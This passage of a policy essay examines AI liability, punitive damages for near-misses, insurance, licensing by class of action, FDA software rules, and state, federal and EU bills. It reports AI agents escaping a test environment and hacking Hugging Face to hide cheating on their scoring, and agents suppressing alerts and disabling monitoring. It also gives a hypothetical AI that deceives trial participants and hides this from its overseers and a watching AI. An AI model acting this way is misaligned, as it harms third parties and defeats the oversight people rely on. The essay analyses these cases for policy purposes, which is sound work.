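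A draft bill that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would remove a similar obstacle in product liability, where victims often have to show that a safer design was available. They would not have to show this if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). That could help victims when the only safe choice was not to release the product at all.

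### The Hugging Face break-in

California has made an argument of this kind against OpenAI. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was training AI agents in an environment that should have been isolated from the internet. According to Soham Mehta of the Foundation for American Innovation, whose account Keith reports, the agents turned a tool for managing software packages into a message board to coordinate. They then got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Mehta said they were looking for information about how OpenAI scored their work, because the scoring might reveal that they had cheated.

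The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the state's complaint as summarised in International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI had not released one of the two models involved, so a law covering only AI products on sale would have missed part of the incident.

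California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that he accuses the company of making AI agents without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect users. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he also calls the hack "the predictable result" of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, and notes that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. A developer that publicises the dangers of its products will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen them.

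Bonta's argument resembles the families' claim that the company should have known it couldn't rule out harm, though he does not sue for negligence. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, so he can name ordinary precautions it could have taken. The case may therefore show whether courts will fault a developer for failing to check its AI, but it is less likely to show how they would treat a developer whose AI nobody could have checked.

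OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has worked extensively to understand and address the behaviour. No court has ruled on the claims.

OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers in this case, but tracing an earlier attack required outside help. In May, attackers uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a registry of shared software, forcing it to suspend new sign-ups. Independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI agents, partly because some package names contained "oai", according to Dickinson Wright. Without those names, the researchers would have had less evidence. OpenAI is still investigating.

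### Damages larger than the firm

If courts trace only 20% of accidents to the firm in the $10 million example, the firm expects to pay $2 million a year for the harm it does and keep $8 million. It would earn only $6 million by checking, so it still deploys without checking.

Courts could make up for the accidents they miss by awarding higher damages for the ones they trace. Damages would have to exceed $2 billion, twice the harm, to change the firm's decision, and would have to be $5 billion, five times the harm, to make it bear the full risk. The table shows what the firm would keep each year if it deployed unchecked, depending on whether it could pay the damages.

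| Damages for each traced accident | A firm that can pay in full keeps | A firm with $300 million in assets keeps |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $8 million | $9.4 million |
| $2 billion | $6 million | $9.4 million |
| $5 billion | $0 | $9.4 million |

The last column doesn't change because a firm can't lose more than it owns. Even if courts traced every accident, a firm with $300 million would expect to pay only $3 million a year and would keep $7 million. No award for the accident itself could make checking the more profitable choice.

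The largest AI developers could pay $5 billion, but they could cause more harm than any company can pay for. Many of the businesses that use their models have much less money. One major provider's terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright. Such a contract doesn't stop an injured stranger from suing the provider, but it can leave the cost with the customer, which is often less able to pay.

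### Charging for near-misses

Weil wants courts to charge companies for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens, while the companies can still pay. Courts would award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss to punish or deter, after a near-miss. In a near-miss, an AI does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done far more.

In his example, an AI runs a clinical trial of a risky drug and can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part. It hides this from its human overseers and from a weaker AI assigned to watch it. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying this AI carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 participants would receive $20 million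 in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

The same idea could work on the firm with $300 million. If it has a near-miss in 10% of years and a court awards $100 million each time, it expects to pay $10 million a year, which equals the full expected harm from the rare $1 billion accident. Unchecked deployment then earns it nothing, compared with $6 million for checking. Even an award slightly above $40 million would make checking more profitable.

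Each award is ten times the yearly expected harm because the firm pays in only one year out of ten. The clinical-trial example doesn't adjust the award this way. If a successful lawsuit were only 10% likely, the award would have to be $20 billion for the developer's expected payment to be the full $2 billion.

Under the scheme, courts could award punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the small harm would also reduce the risk of the large one. Without this condition, a developer could save money by preventing near-misses without reducing the larger risk. In the clinical trial, for example, it could stop the AI from contacting participants but leave it just as deceptive. Checking the AI's actions would be more likely to reduce both risks, so the condition fits a verifiable-only rule fairly well.

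Weil concedes that the scheme works badly if near-misses are rare. A firm with $300 million that has a near-miss less than about once every 75 years would still be better off not checking, even if courts took everything it owned each time. If courts traced only a fifth of its near-misses, the threat would work only if the firm had one at least every 15 years or so.

Near-misses do not seem rare in hacking by AI agents. OpenAI told California that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to International Business Times UK. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models got into outside systems without permission during testing, and Google has said that its Gemini model hacked three companies, according to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. It is harder to say how close any of these came to catastrophe. Other dangers may give no warning.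 The steelmaker's ten-year plan could look sound until its debts come due, and an AI that behaved well until it could do serious harm would produce no near-misses.

Current law is another obstacle. Courts usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they are reluctant to award many times the victim's loss. The award in the clinical-trial example is 200 times the loss. State courts could change these rules, but with a statute, companies would know the rules before the first case.

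Juries would also have to estimate the chance of something that didn't happen. If they put the risk at 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the award would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury at least knows how one system failed. But that knowledge could mislead jurors, since a danger often looks more obvious after an accident.

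Large damages awards for near-misses would give companies a reason to hide such incidents. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force, told developers on 9 October that they must disclose incidents immediately, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). The task force did not specify the penalty for staying silent. To deter companies from hiding incidents, that penalty would have to be larger than the damages they could avoid by staying silent.

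### Consequences nobody can show

The main objection to relying on liability is that courts act on harm that someone can show, while a verifiable-only rule targets consequences that no one can establish. This objection is weaker when the consequences become clear later, as with the hospital blackout, which nobody foresaw but everyone could see once it happened.

Other harms stay hidden. According to NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, people whom an AI has unfairly refused a job or a loan may struggle to prove that an AI was responsible, or even to recognise it.

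It may be hard to prove that the company caused even the blackout. Investigators would have to work out how the software behaved to connect the blackout to the rewrite, and the company's own engineers couldn't do that. The software's obscurity, which kept the engineers from checking it, could therefore protect the company in court.

Reversing the burden of proof would remove that protection, because the court would presume that the software caused the blackout unless the company showed otherwise. A company that understood its software might be able to show this, but one that had installed it unchecked probably couldn't. If the presumption made the firm in the $10 million example pay for 50% of accidents instead of 20%, the firm would keep only $5 million. It would then do better by checking, provided it could pay the damages.

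The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would ease the burden of proof by letting circumstantial evidence support an inference that an AI product was defective, according to National Law Review. Fully reversing the burden would sometimes make companies pay for blackouts that a storm caused. It also wouldn't help people who never realised something had gone wrong.

Mandatory logs could help victims trace harm to its source. A draft of the AI AGENT Act from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) would require some AI agents to keep real-time records of what they do for a user, though the user could tell the agent to delete those records. It would also require these agents to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. The bill is mainly about agents that shop, post and manage accounts for people online (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), so it wouldn't cover the grid.

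A log of the grid rewrite would record which lines the AI changed and when, but not whether the changes were safe. The AI would also have to be unable to tamper with the log. OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring systems, according to the Associated Press. A law could discourage gaps in the log by letting a court assume that missing records would have helped the victim.

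Logs and presumptions do not help when no one notices any harm, but a penalty for unchecked deployment itself could. The firm gains $4 million a year from unchecked deployment, so if inspectors caught it in half of all years, a fine of more than $8 million would make checking more profitable. If they caught it in one year out of ten, the fine would have to exceed $40 million. The firm could pay either amount, and nobody would have to estimate the size of a future disaster.

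This approach needs a clear line between checkable and uncheckable actions, and inspectors to find violations when no victim complains. It is closer to regulation than to a lawsuit over an injury. LawAI, a legal research institute, takes a step towards it by recommending that Congress create duties to test AI for unexpected abilities and to watch for harm after deployment. LawAI also wants the law to hold a person or company responsible when an AI acts without human oversight.

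Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) considers giving companies immunity from liability in exchange for audits and disclosure. The audits and disclosure could reveal unchecked deployment before anyone was hurt. But a company with immunity would have less reason to prevent harms the auditors missed.

### What insurance can add

A firm that can't pay for a disaster could be required to insure against one. Weil proposes requiring more coverage for AIs with more dangerous capabilities. A developer couldn't deploy an AI unless it persuaded an insurer to cover it or investors to put up enough money. The developer would then face the cost of the risk when it deploys the AI, not only after a disaster, and the insurer, a more cautious company, would have a say in the decision.

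In the $10 million example, an insurer that expected to pay for every accident would charge at least $10 million a year. That would eliminate the profit from unchecked deployment, so the firm would check. But insurers base their prices on the claims they expect to pay, so if courts traced only 20% of accidents, the insurer might charge little more than $2 million, and the firm would still deploy without checking. Compulsory insurance ensures there is money to pay victims, but it doesn't help them prove their case.

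Some insurers don't want to cover AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Keith says the risk is hard to price because the technology changes quickly and different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses. One flaw could then lead to thousands of claims at once. If insurers refused to cover uncheckable actions, compulsory insurance would work much like a ban on them. But insurers might also refuse to cover actions that people can check, because they didn't want to assess AI at all.

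The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires US nuclear operators to buy insurance but caps their liability, and the public bears the losses above the cap. Weil rejects this model for AI because it would give developers little reason to worry about the largest disasters.

Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could also leave the people it protects worse off. Suppose an AI sets the wrong dose of a drug and injures a patient who already has health insurance. If the developer is liable, it will insure itself against the injury and raise its prices to cover the premium. Patients then pay twice to insure against the same injury, through their own insurance and through the price of the product. Geistfeld accepts that strict liability may reduce accidents when carelessness is hard to prove, but argues that the extra safety may be worth less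 than the cost of the extra insurance.

This is a good reason to be careful about strict liability for common injuries that most people already insure against. It is less persuasive for the $10 million example, where making the firm check is worth $6 million a year to everyone combined. Duplicate insurance would have to cost more than that to cancel the gain.

### Laws that wait for harm

The Trump administration prefers liability to new AI rules, but US courts have few precedents on how careful AI developers must be. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

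Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would avoid that difficulty by making developers liable for harm even if they took reasonable care. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). A developer would have to pay even if it couldn't have foreseen what its AI would do, but only after the AI had caused harm.

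A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would impose strict liability on developers of the most advanced models. Victims would not have to prove a defect, and developers could not defend themselves by saying the model acted unexpectedly. But the bill covers only catastrophic harm, which developers are least likely to be able to pay for. It would not make them pay for the near-misses that Weil's scheme depends on.

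The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it wasn't careless. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for a claimant to prove the defect or its link to the harm, the claimant need only show that it is likely. The court must then presume it, and the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. If a company refuses to hand over relevant evidence, the court also presumes that its product was defective.

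These presumptions make it riskier to sell AI that its maker can't explain. But only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses, such as injury, damage to property and lost data. Hugging Face could not have used the Directive against OpenAI, and the steelmaker's investors could not use it to recover their money. The Directive also excuses a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. This defence might benefit developers of uncheckable AI most, although member states may limit it.

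### Bills and lawsuits that could act sooner

The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, could apply to some unchecked deployments before they cause harm. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to block operators and developers that attempt or conspire to commit a hacking offence, according to MeriTalk. Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack but failed to add reasonable safeguards.

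The bill covers only hacking, so it wouldn't apply to the grid rewrite or the steel plan. It would also leave courts to decide what counts as reckless. At a Senate hearing the day before the announcement, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports.

California sued OpenAI after a break-in, but the suit could also prevent later harm. It accuses the company of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger or interference that affects a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. It wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

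The state also wants the two OpenAI entities it names as defendants to pay $2,500 each per violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the penalties would total only $400,000. Taking away the profits would matter more, because the court could remove the gain from unchecked testing without calculating the harm. But a company that loses this gain only when it is caught can still expect to profit on average.

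Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants to bar the company from developing new models without safety guardrails that a third party has approved, according to Dickinson Wright. The restriction would apply before a new model had hurt anyone. It would work much like a licence, although a court would impose it on only one company.

Neither lawsuit would bind a developer in China. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, would enforce each other's liability judgments, but doubts it is feasible. Without one, stricter liability in the United States could encourage companies to move their riskiest work abroad.

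## Could licensing keep uncheckable actions off the market?

Licensing could have prevented the grid company's blackout, while a negligence case would come afterwards and probably fail. A licensing law would have required the company to show a regulator what the rewritten software would do before installing it. If the company could not, the old software would have stayed in place, and nobody would have needed to trace the harm or find a defendant who could pay damages.

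### What to license

A regulator could license the developer that builds an AI, the model itself, the operator that uses it, or a class of action such as changes to grid software.

There are only a few leading developers, so a regulator could inspect each one closely, including its internal deployment. But the regulator would learn little from a developer's security and staff about whether an engineer at another company can follow a particular change to the payroll software.

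A model licence suits dangers that come with a model wherever people use it, such as an ability to help make weapons. It is a poor way to limit AI to actions people can check, because the same model can write a forty-line payroll change that people can check and a ten-year plan for a steelmaker that they can't, and the regulator would have to allow both or neither.

An operator licence can depend on the operator's reviewers, their tools and their workload, which partly determine whether an action can be checked. But there are far more operators than developers, and an operator may be competent in only one field. For example, a hospital that can check drug doses may have nobody who can check a rewrite of its network security.

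A licence for a class of action fits the rule best, because it can specify what the AI may change, how much it may change at once and who must review the changes. The regulator would have to keep adding classes as people found new uses for AI, and anything outside the list would need its own application. The operator should probably hold the licence, since it employs the reviewers. Developers would need a separate licence for internal deployment, where there is no outside operator.

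### One application, step by step

Suppose the grid company applies for permission to let an AI change the software that controls which areas lose power when demand exceeds supply. The application covers repairs of up to 200 lines of code and complete rewrites.

The application describes each kind of change and the worst harm it could cause, such as cutting power to a hospital. The company's engineers then forecast the effects of some sample changes, and the company compares their forecasts with results from a simulator that the AI did not build and cannot alter. The company also shows that it can restore the old software within minutes.

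Next, the regulator tests the engineers by planting serious faults in sample changes, and requires them to catch at least 90%. In the short repairs, they catch 47 out of 50, or 94%, but with such a small sample their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 99%. Neither the company nor the regulator can prove whether the engineers meet the standard. The company has to wait because licensing puts the burden of proof on it, whereas it could go ahead if the regulator had the burden.

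The company pays for a larger test, and the engineers catch 282 of 300 faults. That is still 94%, but the plausible range is now about 91% to 96%, so the regulator approves the short repairs. The engineers catch only 11 of 50 faults in the complete rewrites, and the regulator refuses permission for those.

The licence has to preserve the conditions of the test. If the engineers had an hour for each change, the company can't later give them 72 seconds, so the licence limits how many changes each engineer may approve in a day. It also names the AI model, and the company needs a new test before switching to another.

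The regulator can suspend the licence if the engineers fail a surprise test, if the logs have gaps, or if a change has an effect that nobody forecast. Even a harmless unforecast effect is enough, because it means the engineers did not understand what they approved. The licence expires after two years, and the company then has to prove its case again.

A short repair could still contain an undetected fault, especially one that appears only under a pattern of demand the simulator does not cover. But the company could not legally install the complete rewrite that caused the blackout.

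### The exemption for medical software that doctors can review

US medical law already treats software differently depending on whether a professional can review its advice. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, according to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that supports clinical decisions must meet four conditions:

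- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or devices such as heart monitors.
- Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or published studies.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It is intended to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

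The review condition resembles a rule limiting AI to actions people can check, though it concerns the basis for the advice more than the consequences of following it. It also depends on who receives the advice, since software that gives the same advice directly to patients is a device.

Software that fails a condition can still be sold, but it comes under device law, which can require FDA clearance or approval first. A verifiable-only rule could use a similar structure, with a simple exemption for actions that a qualified person can easily check and a full application for everything else. But device law lets a maker sell software whose reasoning no doctor can follow if the maker can show that the software is safe and effective. A verifiable-only rule could allow such software only if the evidence established the consequences well enough for someone to approve each use.

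FDA recommends that the maker meet the review condition by identifying the information the software uses and describing in plain language how it built and tested the algorithm, though it can keep its code secret. The software should also point out missing data and show how its logic applies to the particular patient.

Two of the agency's examples are almost the same product. One program ranks approved chemotherapy drugs by comparing a patient's details with a database of clinical studies. It can be exempt because it gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The other program ranks depression treatments in much the same way, but it is a device because it does neither.

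In another example, an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases suggests what to do after a mammogram. The doctor isn't told which facts from the patient's record it used or which ones mattered most. That makes it a device, even though its maker has published a summary of its performance.

Software that warns of a possible stroke or sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a device partly because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the warning. A grid operator with 30 seconds to approve an AI's decision would have the same problem. But the exemption doesn't depend only on whether doctors can check the advice, since a program that analyses a photograph of a skin lesion is a device however clearly it shows the basis for its result.

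### Do doctors really review the advice?

The review condition depends on what the maker intends the software to let a doctor do. A maker can meet it through good design and labelling, without showing that doctors read the explanation or catch bad advice. The FDA says developers may need to test usability in some cases, but it does not set a minimum share of errors that doctors must catch.

The agency does consider automation bias. It warns that doctors may follow wrong advice or fail to act because the software did not prompt them, and that the bias increases when a decision is urgent. But Green found that the bias persists despite training, and most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment let a dangerous command through. Neither finding is about doctors reviewing treatment advice, but both make it risky to assume that people who can review a recommendation will do so. The planted faults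 in the grid company's application would measure whether reviewers catch errors, which the FDA's approach leaves out.

The FDA used to tell makers to offer doctors several options. It revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued another version on 29 January. Under the new guidance, a program that gives one specific answer still fails the condition about recommendations. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules. In that case, a program may now recommend, for example, a single antibiotic for a doctor to consider.

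Lawyers disagree about how much this changes. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) says more products can reach the market without FDA review, while Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* also says the FDA has relaxed its treatment of single recommendations.

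The FDA has kept its limit on urgent decisions but moved it into the review condition. It still has not explained when a decision counts as urgent, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA has changed its rule on single answers, but a doctor must still be able to review the basis for each one. A single answer may be harder to challenge than a list because the doctor has no alternatives to compare it with.

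The FDA made the January change without asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for more than minor revisions. The FDA commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". A verifiable-only rule could be changed in the same way if its definition of checkable existed only in guidance. Congress could make the definition more stable by putting the main test in the statute, but the test would then be harder to correct.

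### What the state laws and the EU require

California, New York and Illinois regulate developers of the most capable AI models, often called frontier models. Their laws don't require developers to get permission before releasing a model, and the rules don't depend on whether people can check what the model does.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the law relies on companies to design their own safeguards, because they have much of the expertise, and lets public bodies verify their claims. The law is also meant to produce evidence for later legislation.

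New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to have safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. Legislators dropped a requirement for third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. They also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The law may become stricter, because a new state office can write more detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

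Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could find that a company had ignored its own safety plan. But if the plan didn't require people to check the AI's actions, the company could pass the audit without checking any.

The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New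 York.

| Law | Disclosure | Outside scrutiny | Permission before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework and incidents | State verification, no compulsory audit | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety plan and incidents | State office, no compulsory audit | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Safety framework and incidents | Annual independent audit from 2028 | No |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Technical documentation | Commission can evaluate models | No, but the Commission can restrict a model |

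The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after their agents escaped from test environments. But The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the EU law's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission could not intervene when a company does its least checkable work internally.

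### The bills in Washington

The US government has already halted AI models without a licensing law. Anthropic suspended access to two models on 12 June 2026 because of export restrictions, which the government lifted on 30 June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, describes a later letter in which five Democratic senators complained about opaque standards and unpredictable decisions. Under a licensing law, a company would at least know in advance what it had to prove.

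In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner proposed the Secure A.I. Development Act, which would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model at least 21 days before releasing it. The bill defines a frontier model by its ability to perform tasks that pose serious risks (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). Developers that don't comply would face fines of at least $100,000 a day, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. But the NSA could not block a release or order a developer to fix what it found. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* calls this "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime".

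On 29 September, Warner asked the Senate to pass another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, by unanimous consent. Any senator can block that procedure by objecting, and Ted Cruz did (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Warner had told Reuters, in *'I'm not a doomer'*, that Congress should pass safety protocols by the end of the year. He thought a bipartisan bill backed by Cruz and Amy Klobuchar relied too much on reports after an incident. The Senate can still pass Warner's bill through its ordinary process, but the bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January unless it becomes law first.

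Two weeks earlier, Rand Paul had blocked a similar attempt to pass John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which would require developers to build in a way to shut down advanced AI, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). An off switch would help people stop an action they knew was dangerous, but it wouldn't help them tell whether an action was dangerous.

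Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators had also considered a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. Their draft bill would have overridden state AI laws. The bipartisan talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

The House's FRONTIER Act would license the organisations that assess AI companies, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). *The Frontier Act* (2026), the bill's text from Representative Lori Trahan's office,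 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft law with similar thresholds. It would let the government block a model only with a judge's approval, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The News International points out that the law would regulate Anthropic, the company that wrote it.

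Both proposals put the burden of proof on the government, while licensing would put it on the company. This matters most when nobody can check an action, because the government may be unable to show that the danger is imminent or even exists. The grid company's rewrite would have looked safe until the blackout. A blackout that killed three patients would also have fallen far below the threshold.

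An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would make developers join a government testing programme and hand over their code and model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Fines would start at $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The programme would test for dangers such as scheming and loss of control, but only in models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A smaller model that wrote uncheckable grid software would therefore be exempt.

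A federal licensing law looks unlikely soon, unless a serious incident changes President Trump's mind or brings over many Republicans. Trump has resisted anything that could slow the AI industry and has encouraged it to police itself, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), but neither majority is large enough to override a veto.

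### Would the regulator know enough?

Some supporters of licensing base their case on the limits of liability. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that insurance and compensation funds depend on a company being able to pay for harm afterwards, which nobody can do after a catastrophe. This is a good reason to act early, but not evidence that a regulator would make good decisions.

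Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks who would set the criteria and decide whether a model is safe enough. A regulator that knows less than the applicant might approve anything that comes with an impressive report, or refuse anything unfamiliar. The developers may not know enough either. Nat Purser, whose organisation supports compulsory audits of frontier developers, told AP, speaking of the models, that "it's getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing".

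Licensing by class of action makes the regulator's task easier. In the grid example, the regulator had to plant faults that it understood, count how many the engineers caught and confirm that the simulator was independent. It could do this without understanding the AI better than the company did. Martin and Kelly (2026) similarly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that frontier AI rules can use constraints that outsiders can verify and audit. But somebody still has to design realistic faults, and a regulator could struggle to invent faults as subtle as the AI's own.

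Governments can hire experts, but they compete with companies for them. Two contributors to *Trust but Verify* have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, and a third joined California's Office of Emergency Services. The UK's well-regarded AI Security Institute has no legal right to test models before release. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists this among ten gaps in UK law. Other gaps include the lack of any requirement to prove safety before release and the lack of any power to halt deployment.

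Lorica favors using existing laws within each industry. This approach could still include licensing classes of action, because an electricity regulator already knows what a blackout does and a medical regulator knows how to judge a trial. These regulators would need help with AI, but would not have to decide whether a general-purpose model is safe for every possible use.

### Incumbents, delays and work that moves away

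Licensing can protect large companies from competition. If an application costs $3 million, a company with a yearly profit of $10 million would spend 30% of it on applying, while one with a profit of $10 billion would spend 0.03%. Established companies may also help write the standards and choose ones they already meet.

New York and California reduce this problem by reserving their strictest duties for developers with high revenue. A revenue threshold would work badly for a rule about actions, since a small company can also install grid software that nobody understands. It would be better for the regulator to publish its tests and let any company use a licensed procedure if its own reviewers pass them. The first applicant would then pay most of the cost of working out how to check a class of action, so the regulator might have to subsidise that work.

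Waiting for a licence can also do harm. If a medical AI would prevent 200 deaths a year, delaying it six months for review would lead to about 100 more deaths. Paul made a related objection to Kennedy's bill, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. An exemption like the FDA's would let the easy cases through without an application, leaving the regulator more time for the hard ones.

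Deadlines would help too, but their effect depends on what happens when the regulator misses one. Automatic approval would reverse the burden of proof, and an overworked regulator would end up approving the applications it understood least. Automatic refusal would encourage companies to complain and legislators to provide more staff. A temporary licence for a small trial might be a reasonable compromise if the operator could contain and undo any damage.

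Companies could also move their work to places that don't require a licence. The British MPs note that most of the advanced models come from companies in the United States and China, beyond the UK's legal reach. Opponents of US regulation make a similar argument about China, according to Reuters.

Licensing the operator partly avoids this. A British grid company would need a licence to install AI-written software wherever the model came from, and the grid can't move abroad. Licensing would also work for hospitals and banks that serve local customers, provided that inspectors can detect unlicensed use. But a developer that uses an unreleased model for AI research, such as designing its next model, has no local customers to lose, so it could do the same work in a country that requires no licence.

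## Could AI companies bind each other by agreement?

A developer that would move its research abroad to avoid a licence might still keep a promise to its rivals, because if it broke the promise, they could break it too. Companies could make such a promise without waiting for a legislature, and it could cover rivals in different countries. It would last only as long as each company expected to gain from keeping it.

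### When an agreement enforces itself

In the two-firm example, each firm earns $6 million a year if both hold back and $4 million if neither does, while a firm that defects alone earns $10 million. If the firms chose only once, both would defect. But suppose they compete every year, and each warns that it will respond to any defection by never holding back again. Defecting then earns a firm an extra $4 million in the first year but costs it $2 million in every later year.

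The better choice depends on how much the firm values later profit. If it puts a weight of 0.9 on next year's profit, $10 million next year is worth $9 million to it now, and $10 million the year after is worth $8.1 million. For any weight w, the two choices are worth, in millions of dollars:

holding back = 6 ÷ (1 − w)

defecting = 10 + 4w ÷ (1 − w)

Holding back is worth at least as much as defecting when w is two-thirds or more. Most companies would meet this condition in normal times, since even an investor who demands a return of 25% a year uses a weight w of 0.8.

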